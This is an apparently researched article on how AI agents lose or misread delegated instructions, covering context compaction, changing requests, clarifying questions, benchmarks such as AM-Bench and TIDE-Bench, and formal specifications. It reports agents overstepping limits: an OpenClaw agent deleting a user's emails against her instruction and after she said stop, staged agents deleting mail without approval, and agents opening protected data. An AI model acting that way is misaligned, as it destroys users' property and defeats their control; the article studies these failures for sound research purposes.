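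Other details leave room for doubt. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This does not establish that the agent still had the instruction when it violated it, because her question had just repeated the instruction, and a language model can produce a fitting apology without consulting any record of what was in its context an hour earlier. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue responds to a suggestion that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She wrote that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed something and had not worked that part out.

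A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. Her messages were longer, which may or may not be why the agent kept going.

Wang and colleagues staged a similar case to test whether the mechanism is real. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act until told. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted email without approval afterwards. In one of those 30, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into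 the task of deleting promotional and spam messages, which dropped a constraint and replaced the goal.

The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of them. The summary kept the instruction in the other 25, and the agent deleted email in two. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the follow-up message, so they are less informative than 100 separate trials, but the difference is large. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore made unauthorised deletion more likely, although having it in context did not reliably prevent deletion. Yue's explanation is plausible on this evidence, but a test with a different model and a staged inbox can't establish what happened in her inbox.

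### When the user changes the request

Yue still wanted the agent to wait, so the instruction should have stayed. Often, though, the user no longer wants something they asked for earlier, and the agent has to discard it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tasks that a program or another model can grade, including coding, mathematics, database queries and function calls (in which a model fills in the fields of a command to other software).

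The researchers split each task into requirements and had a language model play a user who reveals them over a conversation. The user later replaces some values, such as the programming language, and withdraws some conditions. The researchers included a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade. By the end, the user's requirements match those of the original task, so the same grader can mark a model that received the task all at once and a model that had to follow the changes.

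Each of eight models earned full marks on 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when it received the final request directly, but on 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes to the request. In a separate comparison, one model averaged 0.78 out of 1 on the direct request, 0.47 in a conversation where the user changed the request, and 0.73 in an equally long conversation where the user changed nothing, so length alone does not explain the drop.

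Function calling was the exception in a larger trial with another model, where the success rate rose from 65.7% to 70.5% as the number of outdated values and conditions grew. That is a gain of five tasks out of 105, and it does not mean that changes help. On a smaller set of 21 function-calling tasks, the same model's success rate was 29 to 43 percentage points lower after a changing conversation than when it got the final request directly.

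In function calls, agents often left out what users had withdrawn, but when users replaced a value, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field. If a traveller moved the return flight to 14 May, the agent might enter 14 May as the departure date. This mistake doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of error. A checklist that looked only for the new date would find it and miss the mistake, so a restatement has to show which field each value belongs to.

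Summaries made little difference on these tasks. One system that kept a running summary scored 0.354 and another that compacted the history scored 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the unaided conversation. A summary can keep both the old value and the new one without marking which is current. The researchers' own system, which updates a list of current requirements after every message, scored 0.467. When they supplied the exact final requirements but left the old conversation in place, the score rose to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for the direct request. Outdated text seems to interfere even when the model has the correct requirements.

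*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIDE-Bench, in which a model turns a user's questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its 1,542 conversations are built from 514 database queries, each in three versions: one with an ambiguous question, one where the user changes the request, and one with both. A change may replace a value, remove a condition or ask for different columns.

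All 12 models appeared to notice the change at least 94.9% of the time, but only about 45% to 55% of their revised queries returned the right answer. The gap is partly due to the researchers counting a model as noticing if its new query removes or alters any element of the old one, even the wrong condition. A wrong final answer may also come from a mistake made before the user changed anything. Removing a condition gives the simplest new query, but it was the hardest type of change for ten of the 12 models. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out which earlier condition the user is taking back.

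A model can also make a requested change correctly while keeping an earlier misreading. In one conversation, a user asked which coaches had disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010, then asked for all years. Two models removed the dates as requested. But both had been counting only the games played under each coach, when the intended measure was the team's record over the whole season. They repeated this mistake in the new query, and a check of only what had changed would have missed it.

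### Keeping the original beside every rewrite

One proposed remedy is to keep the user's original words and store each rewrite next to them as a numbered version. A delegator, or a program acting for them, could then compare any version with the original. The rewriter could also work from the original each time instead of from its last rewrite. In the illustration with ten constraints, the chance that the latest version keeps all ten would then be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, after any number of rewrites, compared with 55% after three rewrites that each build on the last.

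Storing the user's messages need not take much space. In the research sessions that Wang and colleagues used, a single user message started about 310 turns of conversation and tool use, and in the coding and tool sessions users wrote about nine turns out of 120. The agent's own work and the material it has read fill most of the context window, as with the large inbox that followed Yue's one-sentence instruction.

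OpenClaw already offers a partial version of this. According to Tom's Hardware, text in a file called MEMORY.md survives compaction, while instructions in the chat may not. After the deletions, the agent wrote Yue's rule into that file. But this helps only users who already know the difference. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) criticizes the interface for not treating Yue's constraint as durable.

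Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the remedy. They built a component that picks out side constraints, stores them apart from the summary and reattaches them after compaction. It kept more than 90% of the inserted constraints in all three kinds of session that had them, and models then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of test questions. A summariser that was only told to look out for constraints kept fewer than 40% of them in the chat sessions. So separate storage works much better than a reminder, at least for constraints that the component recognises. It still relies on a model to decide which of the user's words are constraints, and keeping every word would avoid this.

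Salle and colleagues went further and saved the entire session to a file before each compaction, then told the agent where to find it. A saved original is useful only if someone or something consults it. Saving the session did not improve scores on any benchmark, and one model's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Benchmark scores barely change when rules are lost, so this result does not show whether the agents followed more of the rules.

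The experiments with changing requests suggest a different problem with keeping everything in the model's own context. The full history includes instructions the user has withdrawn, and models did worse with that history in context even when they also had the correct final request. The delegator may therefore need the complete record while the agent works from a current version. Each later message would need a note of what it replaced, and the hotel's price limit would stay in the record but be marked as withdrawn. Deciding what a message replaces also requires interpretation, and removing a condition was the change most models in TIDE-Bench handled worst.

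Some systems already use the original request alongside the rewrite. WeChat ranks videos by their relevance to both queries, which limits the damage from a bad rewrite. The published trial varied how the system found videos, so it did not test the effect of keeping the original query. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that agents pass on the original objective when they delegate work to one another, so that an operator can trace an action back to it, but the paper presents a design without experimental results. None of this work tests the complete remedy, which is to show the person who made the request both the original and its successive versions.

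## Asking the user, or stating an assumption and going ahead

An agent that keeps the user's original words can still lack information the user left out. When a request leaves something important unclear, the agent can ask about it, or it can choose an interpretation, tell the user which one it chose, and go ahead. It can also choose without telling the user, which takes none of the user's attention but gives them nothing to check.

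### What a question reveals

A clarifying question restates only part of the request. Suppose the agent with the shared folder asks, "By old files, do you mean the ones nobody has opened for two years, or drafts that have a newer version?" The delegator learns that the agent sees two readings of "old" and has not settled on either, but not how it has understood "clear out". The agent could ask the same question whether it had decided that "clear out" means "delete" or had never considered archiving. A delegator who answers "the drafts" could lose files they wanted to keep.

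An early benchmark illustrates this limit. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), a set of more than 1,300 tasks for testing whether a model notices what a request leaves out. GPT-4 generated the tasks, and human annotators, starting from its suggestions, listed the missing details and graded their importance. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the missing details are the city, which has the highest grade, and the meaning of "best". In a sample conversation, the assistant asks about both. The simulated user answers, then adds that they want hot yoga, which the annotators had not listed and the assistant had not asked about. The simulated user mentioned it because the researchers had told it to give a long reply with new information.

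Qian and colleagues also trained a small model to ask such questions before an agent starts work. They report that it correctly judged whether a task was vague over 85% of the time. But 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so calling every task vague would have been right 88% of the time. With only 13 clear tasks, the test gives little evidence of how often the model asks needless questions. The more informative result is that the model recovered over 70% of the most important missing details, when other open models seldom asked for them.

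### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the agent has misread the request on some point, *L* the loss if it acts on the misreading, and *c* the cost of a question in the delegator's time and attention. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose a question costs $2 of the user's attention. Asking is worthwhile for a 10% chance of a $200 error, where the expected loss is $20, but not for a 10% chance of a $5 error, where it is 50 cents. The break-even probability of error is *c*/*L*, the cost of asking divided by the loss from the error. The agent should therefore ask about the $200 error unless it is at least 99% sure of its reading, but it can go ahead with the $5 one if it is at least 60% sure.

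The rule goes back to software that offered help without being asked. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, describes LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read the email a user had just opened and offered to put a meeting in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then acted, asked or did nothing. Horvitz gave each combination of what LookOut did and what the user wanted a value between 0 and 1. The values below are invented, but they follow the order he describes.

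| | User wants a calendar entry | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If *q* is the probability that the user wants the entry, the expected value is *q* for acting, 0.9 for asking, and *q* × 0.5 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 − 0.5*q* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore best when *q* is below 0.2, asking when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and acting when it is above 0.9. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut's threshold for opening one should be higher then.

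A delegator has already asked for help, so doing nothing is seldom right, and the agent mostly has to choose between asking and acting. If a correct action has value 0, a misreading −*L*, and a question −*c* whatever the answer, then acting is worth −*pL* on average and asking −*c*, which gives the rule above.

The loss has to include harm to other people. In the gym case, Bird lost nothing when his agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, so an agent that counted only its delegator's losses would have had no reason to ask. Asking also helps less when the delegator doesn't know the answer or answers without understanding the question, though it takes just as much of their time.

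When a mistake is easy to correct, stating an assumption is often better than either asking or going ahead silently. Suppose the $5 error costs only $1 if the delegator catches it early, and reading a one-line assumption takes 10 cents' worth of attention. If the delegator always catches the error, stating the assumption costs 20 cents on average (10 cents for reading plus 10% of $1). Going ahead silently costs 50 cents on average, and asking costs $2. Before an irreversible action, stating an assumption helps only if the agent then waits for a reply, which amounts to asking.

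Small assumptions also add up. Suppose a request leaves 20 points open, and the agent's assumption about each has an independent 10% chance of causing a $5 error. The expected loss on each point is 50 cents, too little to justify a $2 question. But the agent has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one wrong, and the expected loss across all 20 is $10. Asking about them all would cost $40. A list of the assumptions would cost $2 to read, at 10 cents each, and another $2 on average to correct, provided the delegator read every line.

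### Why the probability is hard to estimate

LookOut had an easier problem than a modern agent. It only had to estimate the probability that the user would want the calendar, and its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could keep learning from whether the user opened the calendar after reading a message. An agent given a free-form request has no fixed list of possible interpretations and seldom gets such clear feedback, because users don't correct misreadings they haven't noticed.

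The agent also has to think of a reading before it can give it a probability. If it rates three readings at 90%, 8% and 2%, it has in effect given any fourth reading a probability of zero, which makes *pL* zero however large the loss. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, a guide for designers titled "Disambiguate before acting", recommends asking questions when a system can compute its own uncertainty and list the probable interpretations. Those conditions are hardest to meet for limits that nobody thought to mention. The loss can also be hard to estimate, since an agent may not know in advance whether it can undo a step.

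### AM-Bench

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when parts of a request are unclear or missing. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include scheduling a meeting, setting file permissions and compiling a sales report. The complete request for each task gives the goal, the context (which inputs to use and how to submit the result) and the constraints on what the agent may do. Each task also has six variants, which each make one of these parts ambiguous or leave it out.

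The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. With three attempts at every task and variant, this came to 20,160 runs. A program checked whether the agent had finished the intended task, and separately whether it had kept to all the limits in the complete request, including any that the variant had removed. The researchers counted a run as asking if the agent explicitly asked the user for information or permission at least once, although nobody answered these requests.

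| What was unclear | Finished | Kept the limits | Did both | Asked | Did both, estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
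| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the request lacked a goal, agents usually failed to finish, and they asked the user in almost a third of runs. When it lacked constraints, they finished as often as with a complete request, but they kept to the limits in fewer than one run in 20 and asked in about as few. A missing goal gives the agent a reason to ask because, unlike a missing limit, it gets in the way of the work.

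Some of these completion rates partly measure how often agents guessed a hidden goal. In one task, the complete request is for the number of lines in a file, but the ambiguous version is to "pick a suitable summary". An agent that wrote a sensible paragraph about the file would fail the task.

The result for missing constraints has a more serious problem. In the meeting task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data. The version without constraints drops the ban and the warnings and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opened the packet was following its instructions. The researchers' instructions for writing the variants allow this kind of encouragement in other tasks too, so the score of zero is a poor measure of how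 often agents cross an unstated limit in ordinary work.

The ambiguous version is better evidence about whether agents ask, because its instructions raise the question of access. They still forbid clearly secret material, but they tell the agent to decide whether it needs the profile, which the tool's description presents as part of the submission process. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in 5.8% of runs and broke the limits in more than half.

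Because nobody answered the agents, Huang and colleagues had to estimate how much asking would have helped. Wherever an agent asked, they replaced the outcome with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. If *J* is 1 for a run that finished within the limits and 0 otherwise, *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, and *F* is that average, the estimated outcome is

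(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

For missing constraints, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and the matching complete requests succeeded 64.8% of the time. The estimated gain from asking is 0.049 × 0.648, or about 3.2 percentage points. If the agents had asked in every run, the same formula puts their success rate at 76.5%, the rate for complete requests, so by this estimate they asked too rarely.

However, the formula overstates the benefit of asking questions. It assumes that any question will restore all the information missing from the request, so a user asked "Which company do you mean?" would also list the files the agent must not touch. It also doesn't count any limit the agent broke before it asked. On the other hand, Codex ran in a non-interactive mode, and agents may ask more often in a product where a user can answer.

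How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw than in NullClaw. A delegator therefore can't tell from the model alone how readily an agent will ask. Not all the extra questions in NullClaw were useful, since the rate of asking on complete requests was also about six percentage points higher there than in the other harnesses.

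### Questions from coding agents

Programming is a convenient field for studying clarification because tests can show whether the agent built the right thing. An agent can also phrase a question as a test case, offering the user two possible outputs for the same input. According to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), earlier benchmarks mostly concern single functions or repairs to existing code, where a misunderstanding usually has local effects. When an agent builds a whole project, a missing requirement can affect the architecture, the public interfaces and the choice of dependencies. A misreading may be no more likely in a whole project, but it does more damage, so more questions are worth asking.

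Coding agents seem to pay the least attention to constraints and to checking the result, which are the requirements a user could most easily leave unsaid. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what three agents wrote and did with a list of points they should have established before changing any code. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and checking the result. Codex and OpenCode scored lower on the first category and showed the same decline across the three. These figures indicate how little about constraints a delegator would find in the record, but they don't directly measure what the agents noticed, because an agent may take account of a constraint without recording it.

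A benchmark's instructions can affect how often agents ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming tasks ambiguous by removing conditions or replacing precise terms with vague ones. Its prompt then tells the agent to ask clarifying questions if anything is unclear and not to guess. This is a fair test of whether an agent can ask good questions, but not of whether it would ask without being told to.

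*SWE-Clar* (2026) comes closer to the delegator's problem. Nine coding models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, discuss 100 new software projects with a simulated client whose initial requirements are incomplete. After the discussion, the benchmark scores the models' answers to questions about the requirements separately from the software they build, which must pass every acceptance test. A model might describe the client's wishes correctly but build something else, in which case asking more questions would not have helped.

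### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition gives the example of a model that could misunderstand the request "clean up my desktop" and delete all the files. To reduce this risk, the model should reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The document also calls for extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a file.

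These rules would probably let an agent sort the files on the desktop into folders without asking, because sorting fits most readings of "clean up" and the user can undo it. The agent should ask before deleting files, because deletion fits only some readings. But "as appropriate" does not specify how sure an agent has to be, so two models could ask at very different rates and both arguably follow the rule.

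Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* would treat the same request differently. The product's designers, with help from machine-learning specialists, would set how uncertain the system must be before it asks the user instead of going ahead. When it asks, it might show a short menu, such as "sort into folders", "archive" and "delete", with the most likely option first. The menu shows the user which interpretations the system has considered, although Microsoft warns that the options may be irrelevant or too similar. The pattern does not include stating an assumption and going ahead.

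An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate," according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. The post lists it as a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's levels of authority. In the October 2025 edition, context or a user's history can implicitly override a guideline. This makes sense for a user who plainly finds questions a nuisance, but it also means that the agent may stop stating its assumptions because of a preference it has only inferred.

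Under another of OpenAI's rules, when it is unclear whether a user is following up or starting afresh, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, if that is plausible. For the user who switched from Italian to Mexican food, the agent would lean towards keeping "near the station". This saves a question, but the user can correct the assumption only if the agent mentions that it has kept the condition. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so the rules are evidence of what the company intends but only weak evidence of what an agent will do.

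### Too many questions and too few

Whenever an agent asks a question, the delegator has to do part of the work. If it asks about everything the request leaves open, the delegator ends up writing the detailed instructions they hoped to avoid. Users complain about these questions, and also about agents that never ask. Microsoft warns that these questions interrupt the user's flow and can turn into endless loops. They cause even more trouble when the delegator is away, because a trivial question at midnight can hold up a job until morning.

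An agent that asks too few questions makes choices that the delegator will have to answer for. Huang and colleagues advise users to state their constraints first, because agents rarely ask about them. This advice is sensible for limits people know they have, such as a budget or a confidential folder, but it would not have helped Bird.

LookOut still asked questions, but it had some ways of making them less of a burden. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. It also waited before offering help, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages. If nobody answered its question, it apologised and disappeared, which was safe because nothing had happened yet. An agent in the middle of a delegated job can't withdraw as safely when the user doesn't answer, because the work would be left unfinished, but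 to continue it would have to treat silence as permission.

An agent can often avoid that choice by doing the harmless part of the work first. In one AM-Bench run, GLM-5.3 had to set permissions on a shared directory, but the request did not specify which ones. It listed its tools and read the policy, then asked what configuration the user wanted and what final action to take. It had not yet created the directory or changed any permissions, so there was nothing to undo.

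## Turning a request into tests, typed fields and formal specifications

Ordinary software can check finished work against a *specification*, a statement of requirements precise enough for a program to test, but not against a plain-language answer to a clarifying question. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title phrase for the automatic translation of what a user wants into such specifications. Because the translation restates the request, it helps the delegator only if they can tell when it is wrong.

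### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while a program that removes every number appearing more than once returns [1, 3, 4]. Language models typically write the first program, and its code looks right even to someone who wanted the second.

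One example can separate the two readings if its input is well chosen. "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4]" rules out the program that keeps a copy of the 2. An example built on [1, 2, 3] would fit either reading, like the vague paraphrase about old files, because both programs return that list unchanged. Even the first example fits other rules, such as deleting every 2.

A *postcondition* is a rule that the result must obey for any input. The one Lahiri gives for the second reading requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the original list, and no others. This rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the original list.

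However, the postcondition accepts [4, 3, 1], and even [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither part restricts the order of the result or how often a number may appear in it. It resolves the ambiguity it was written for, but it still allows repeated numbers, even though nobody would have thought the request ambiguous on that point.

### What each kind of specification guarantees

Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from single tests to complete descriptions in special-purpose languages. Specifications closer to the complete end give stronger guarantees, but fewer people can read them.

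| Kind | Example | What it guarantees | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4] | The program is right on this input | Anyone who knows what they want, if the values are simple |
| Code contract | The postcondition above, written in Python | The program reports a violation whenever one occurs during use | Programmers |
| Logical contract | The same rule in a language such as Dafny | A verifier proves that the program obeys the rule on every possible input | People trained in formal logic, with some difficulty |
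| Domain-specific language | A description of the format of a network message | Software generates a program that matches the description | Specialists who have learned the notation |

Dafny is a programming language that places rules alongside the code, and a *verifier*, a program that looks for mathematical proofs, tries to prove that the code obeys them. A domain-specific language goes further, with a specification complete enough to replace the code. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which reads the English documents that define network protocols and writes precise descriptions of the message formats. Other software then turns the descriptions into programs. 3DGen has done this for 20 formats. All these guarantees cover only whether the program matches its specification, so if 3DGen misreads the English document, the generated program will contain the same mistake.

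A specification can be useful even if the user never reads it. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs collected from large Java projects. The code and the postcondition each express the model's understanding of the task, so comparing them can reveal an error in either one, but not a misreading that both contain.

### Testing a specification

A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects wrong ones. Neither property is enough on its own, because a rule that accepts everything is sound and one that rejects everything is complete, yet both rules are useless.

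Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, estimates both properties from tests, without needing a program that does the task. Let *T* be a set of pairs (*i*, *o*), each an input with its correct output, and let *φ*(*i*, *o*) mean that the specification accepts output *o* for input *i*. The specification is sound with respect to *T* if *φ*(*i*, *o*) holds for every pair. To estimate completeness, a script alters each correct output in up to five ways, for instance by dropping a number from a list, and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects:

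completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

One of the specifications Lahiri tested, written by GPT-4, was for finding the common elements of two lists. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The specification had two rules. Every number in the result must be in both lists, and no number can appear in the result twice. Researchers who reviewed it by hand had rated it "strong", their top category.

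The specification correctly accepts [4, 5] and rejects [6], which is in only one of the lists. But it also accepts the incomplete results [4] and [5], and its completeness score was 0.6. The first rule is a one-way implication, so it forbids numbers that don't belong in the result but doesn't require the ones that do. An empty list therefore passes for any input, because it contains nothing that could break either rule. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes the specification.

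The scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but they showed that at least two other specifications labelled "strong" were too weak. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only a result at least as large as every difference, so for the list [2, 5, 9] it would accept a million. In three more cases, a specification failed the soundness check because of a mistake in the test, such as giving the cube of 5 as 25.

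These scores depend heavily on the tests and the alterations. Lahiri's script altered lists by dropping or inserting a number, never by changing the order, so a specification that allowed the wrong order would not have lost any points. The script could also handle only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. A more basic limit is that somebody has to supply the correct outputs. A benchmark includes them, but a person who delegates a new task doesn't have them. In the 2026 article, Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

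### Asking the user about results

If the user is the only judge, a system should ask questions that the user can answer easily and that rule out as many misreadings as possible. Lahiri and colleagues developed TiCoder to do this in programming, and first described it in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it with programmers.

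In one TiCoder example, a user asks for a function that returns true if a piece of text contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and looks for tests that some programs pass and others fail. It might then ask the user whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. A user who had exactly two sequences in mind says no, and TiCoder discards the programs that return true for it. It might next ask about "aa_bb". If the user replies that the function doesn't need to handle an input, TiCoder discards nothing. After a few rounds, the user receives the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the approved tests.

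TiCoder picks its questions by how evenly they divide the candidates. If *P* programs pass a test and *F* fail it, the test's score is

min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*).

With 100 candidate programs, a test that splits them 50 to 50 scores 1 and eliminates half of them whatever the user answers. A 90 to 10 split scores about 0.11, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. This is a practical way to find ambiguities in a request, since the user doesn't have to notice them first.

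TiCoder's ranking fails when all the candidate programs share one misreading. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers from a central controller. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying it within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote only programs that copied from the controller. TiCoder's ranking would have found no difference among those programs in where they copied the file from.

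### The study of 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three short programming tasks. For each task, participants saw a description and five programs, four of them faulty, that were written by GPT-3.5 or taken from a benchmark. They had to say which program, if any, was correct. Each participant did one task without tests, one after judging whether two proposed tests were right, and one after supplying the correct outputs for two inputs. In the last two conditions, the system removed programs that conflicted with the participant's answers.

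| Condition | Correct evaluation | Mental effort (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| Judging proposed tests | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| Supplying the outputs | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% and the reductions in effort were statistically significant. The improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not.

The gain from judging tests is large, but the study's design favoured the tests. The researchers chose ones that were sure to catch one or two of the faulty programs, so participants who judged them correctly had only three or four programs left and a better chance of guessing right. All three tasks were short functions meant for beginners. Most participants were PhD students, although Lahiri's later article calls them professional developers. More importantly for a delegator, participants compared programs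 with a description they were given instead of writing the request themselves. The study therefore shows that tests help people apply a stated intent, but not how well tests bring out an intent that people haven't yet put into words.

Some participants made mistakes on a task that asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly accepted it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, and the researchers recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

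On a larger set of 427 problems, the researchers used the benchmark's own solution instead of a user to answer the questions, so every answer was correct. GPT-4 Turbo's top suggestion was right for 69.8% of problems with no questions, 80.7% after one question and 83.1% after five. The model is old and real users make mistakes, but the results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the first well-chosen question.

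### A typed contract for other tasks

Most delegated errands have no list of inputs and correct outputs. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose turning the request into a four-part contract instead. Their example is an employee's request to "rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting".

| Part of the contract | What it settles | For the rebooked trip |
|---|---|---|
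| Semantic | What the task means and what counts as done | Which traveller and booking; arrival before the meeting starts; same cabin unless someone approves a change |
| Evidentiary | Which information the agent may rely on | The current booking and travel policy; flight availability less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedural | Which steps the agent may take | Retrieve the booking, check the policy, search for alternatives, hold a fare; release the hold if approval fails |
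| Institutional | What the agent has the authority to do | Act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by at most 200; otherwise ask for approval |

The contract is *typed*, meaning each entry is of a fixed kind, such as a booking number, a time limit or a list of permitted sources. Software can then check that an entry is present and has the right form, and look up the record that fills it.

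Together the four parts define a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that the agent has permission to take without asking again. If *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent, the envelope is

*D* = {*a* in *A* : *a* satisfies the semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions}.

The agent acts within the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it either refers the matter to someone with authority or does nothing. It may hold a seat on a slightly more expensive domestic flight and draft a message about it, but it must ask when the fare increase is close to the limit. An agent can seldom be certain that an action meets all four conditions, so Armesto and Kolb require a higher probability that it does when the action is more severe. This resembles the rule for when an agent should ask a question.

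The envelope also needs conditions on sequences of actions, because checking each action separately can miss violations. For example, an employee may be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to approve a payment they drafted.

The proposal's main attraction is that an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. A paragraph about the trip can look complete without the meeting time, but a form would show a blank, and the contract instructs the agent to ask when that entry is missing. In the gym case, a booking form would have raised the question Bird never thought of only if its designer had thought to include the field "whose reservations may the agent change?"

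Typed fields can also look more exact than they are. The sample contract limits the fare increase to 200 without naming a currency. It also lists the conditions for acting "autonomously" without naming the action. A manager who read only that line could reasonably conclude that the agent may buy the new ticket, although the list of steps elsewhere in the contract says it may only hold the fare.

Armesto and Kolb propose their scheme without testing it experimentally. They predict that clarifying the least settled part of the contract will often help more than letting the model think longer, and they describe how to test this. Nobody has yet shown that people using the scheme write contracts correctly or catch misreadings by reading them.

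### How well models fill in the fields

*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested ten small language models on turning 716 requests from computer network operators into service targets. Each target has typed fields for the quantity, the comparison, the value and the unit. An operator might ask for a service to run on the edge (small computers close to the users, rather than a distant data centre), on a machine with "at least 4 CPU cores" and "the lowest memory utilization". The models also received a snapshot of the network's current state.

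The best set-up scored 0.943 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong targets. It got the complete set of targets right for 87.9% of the valid requests.

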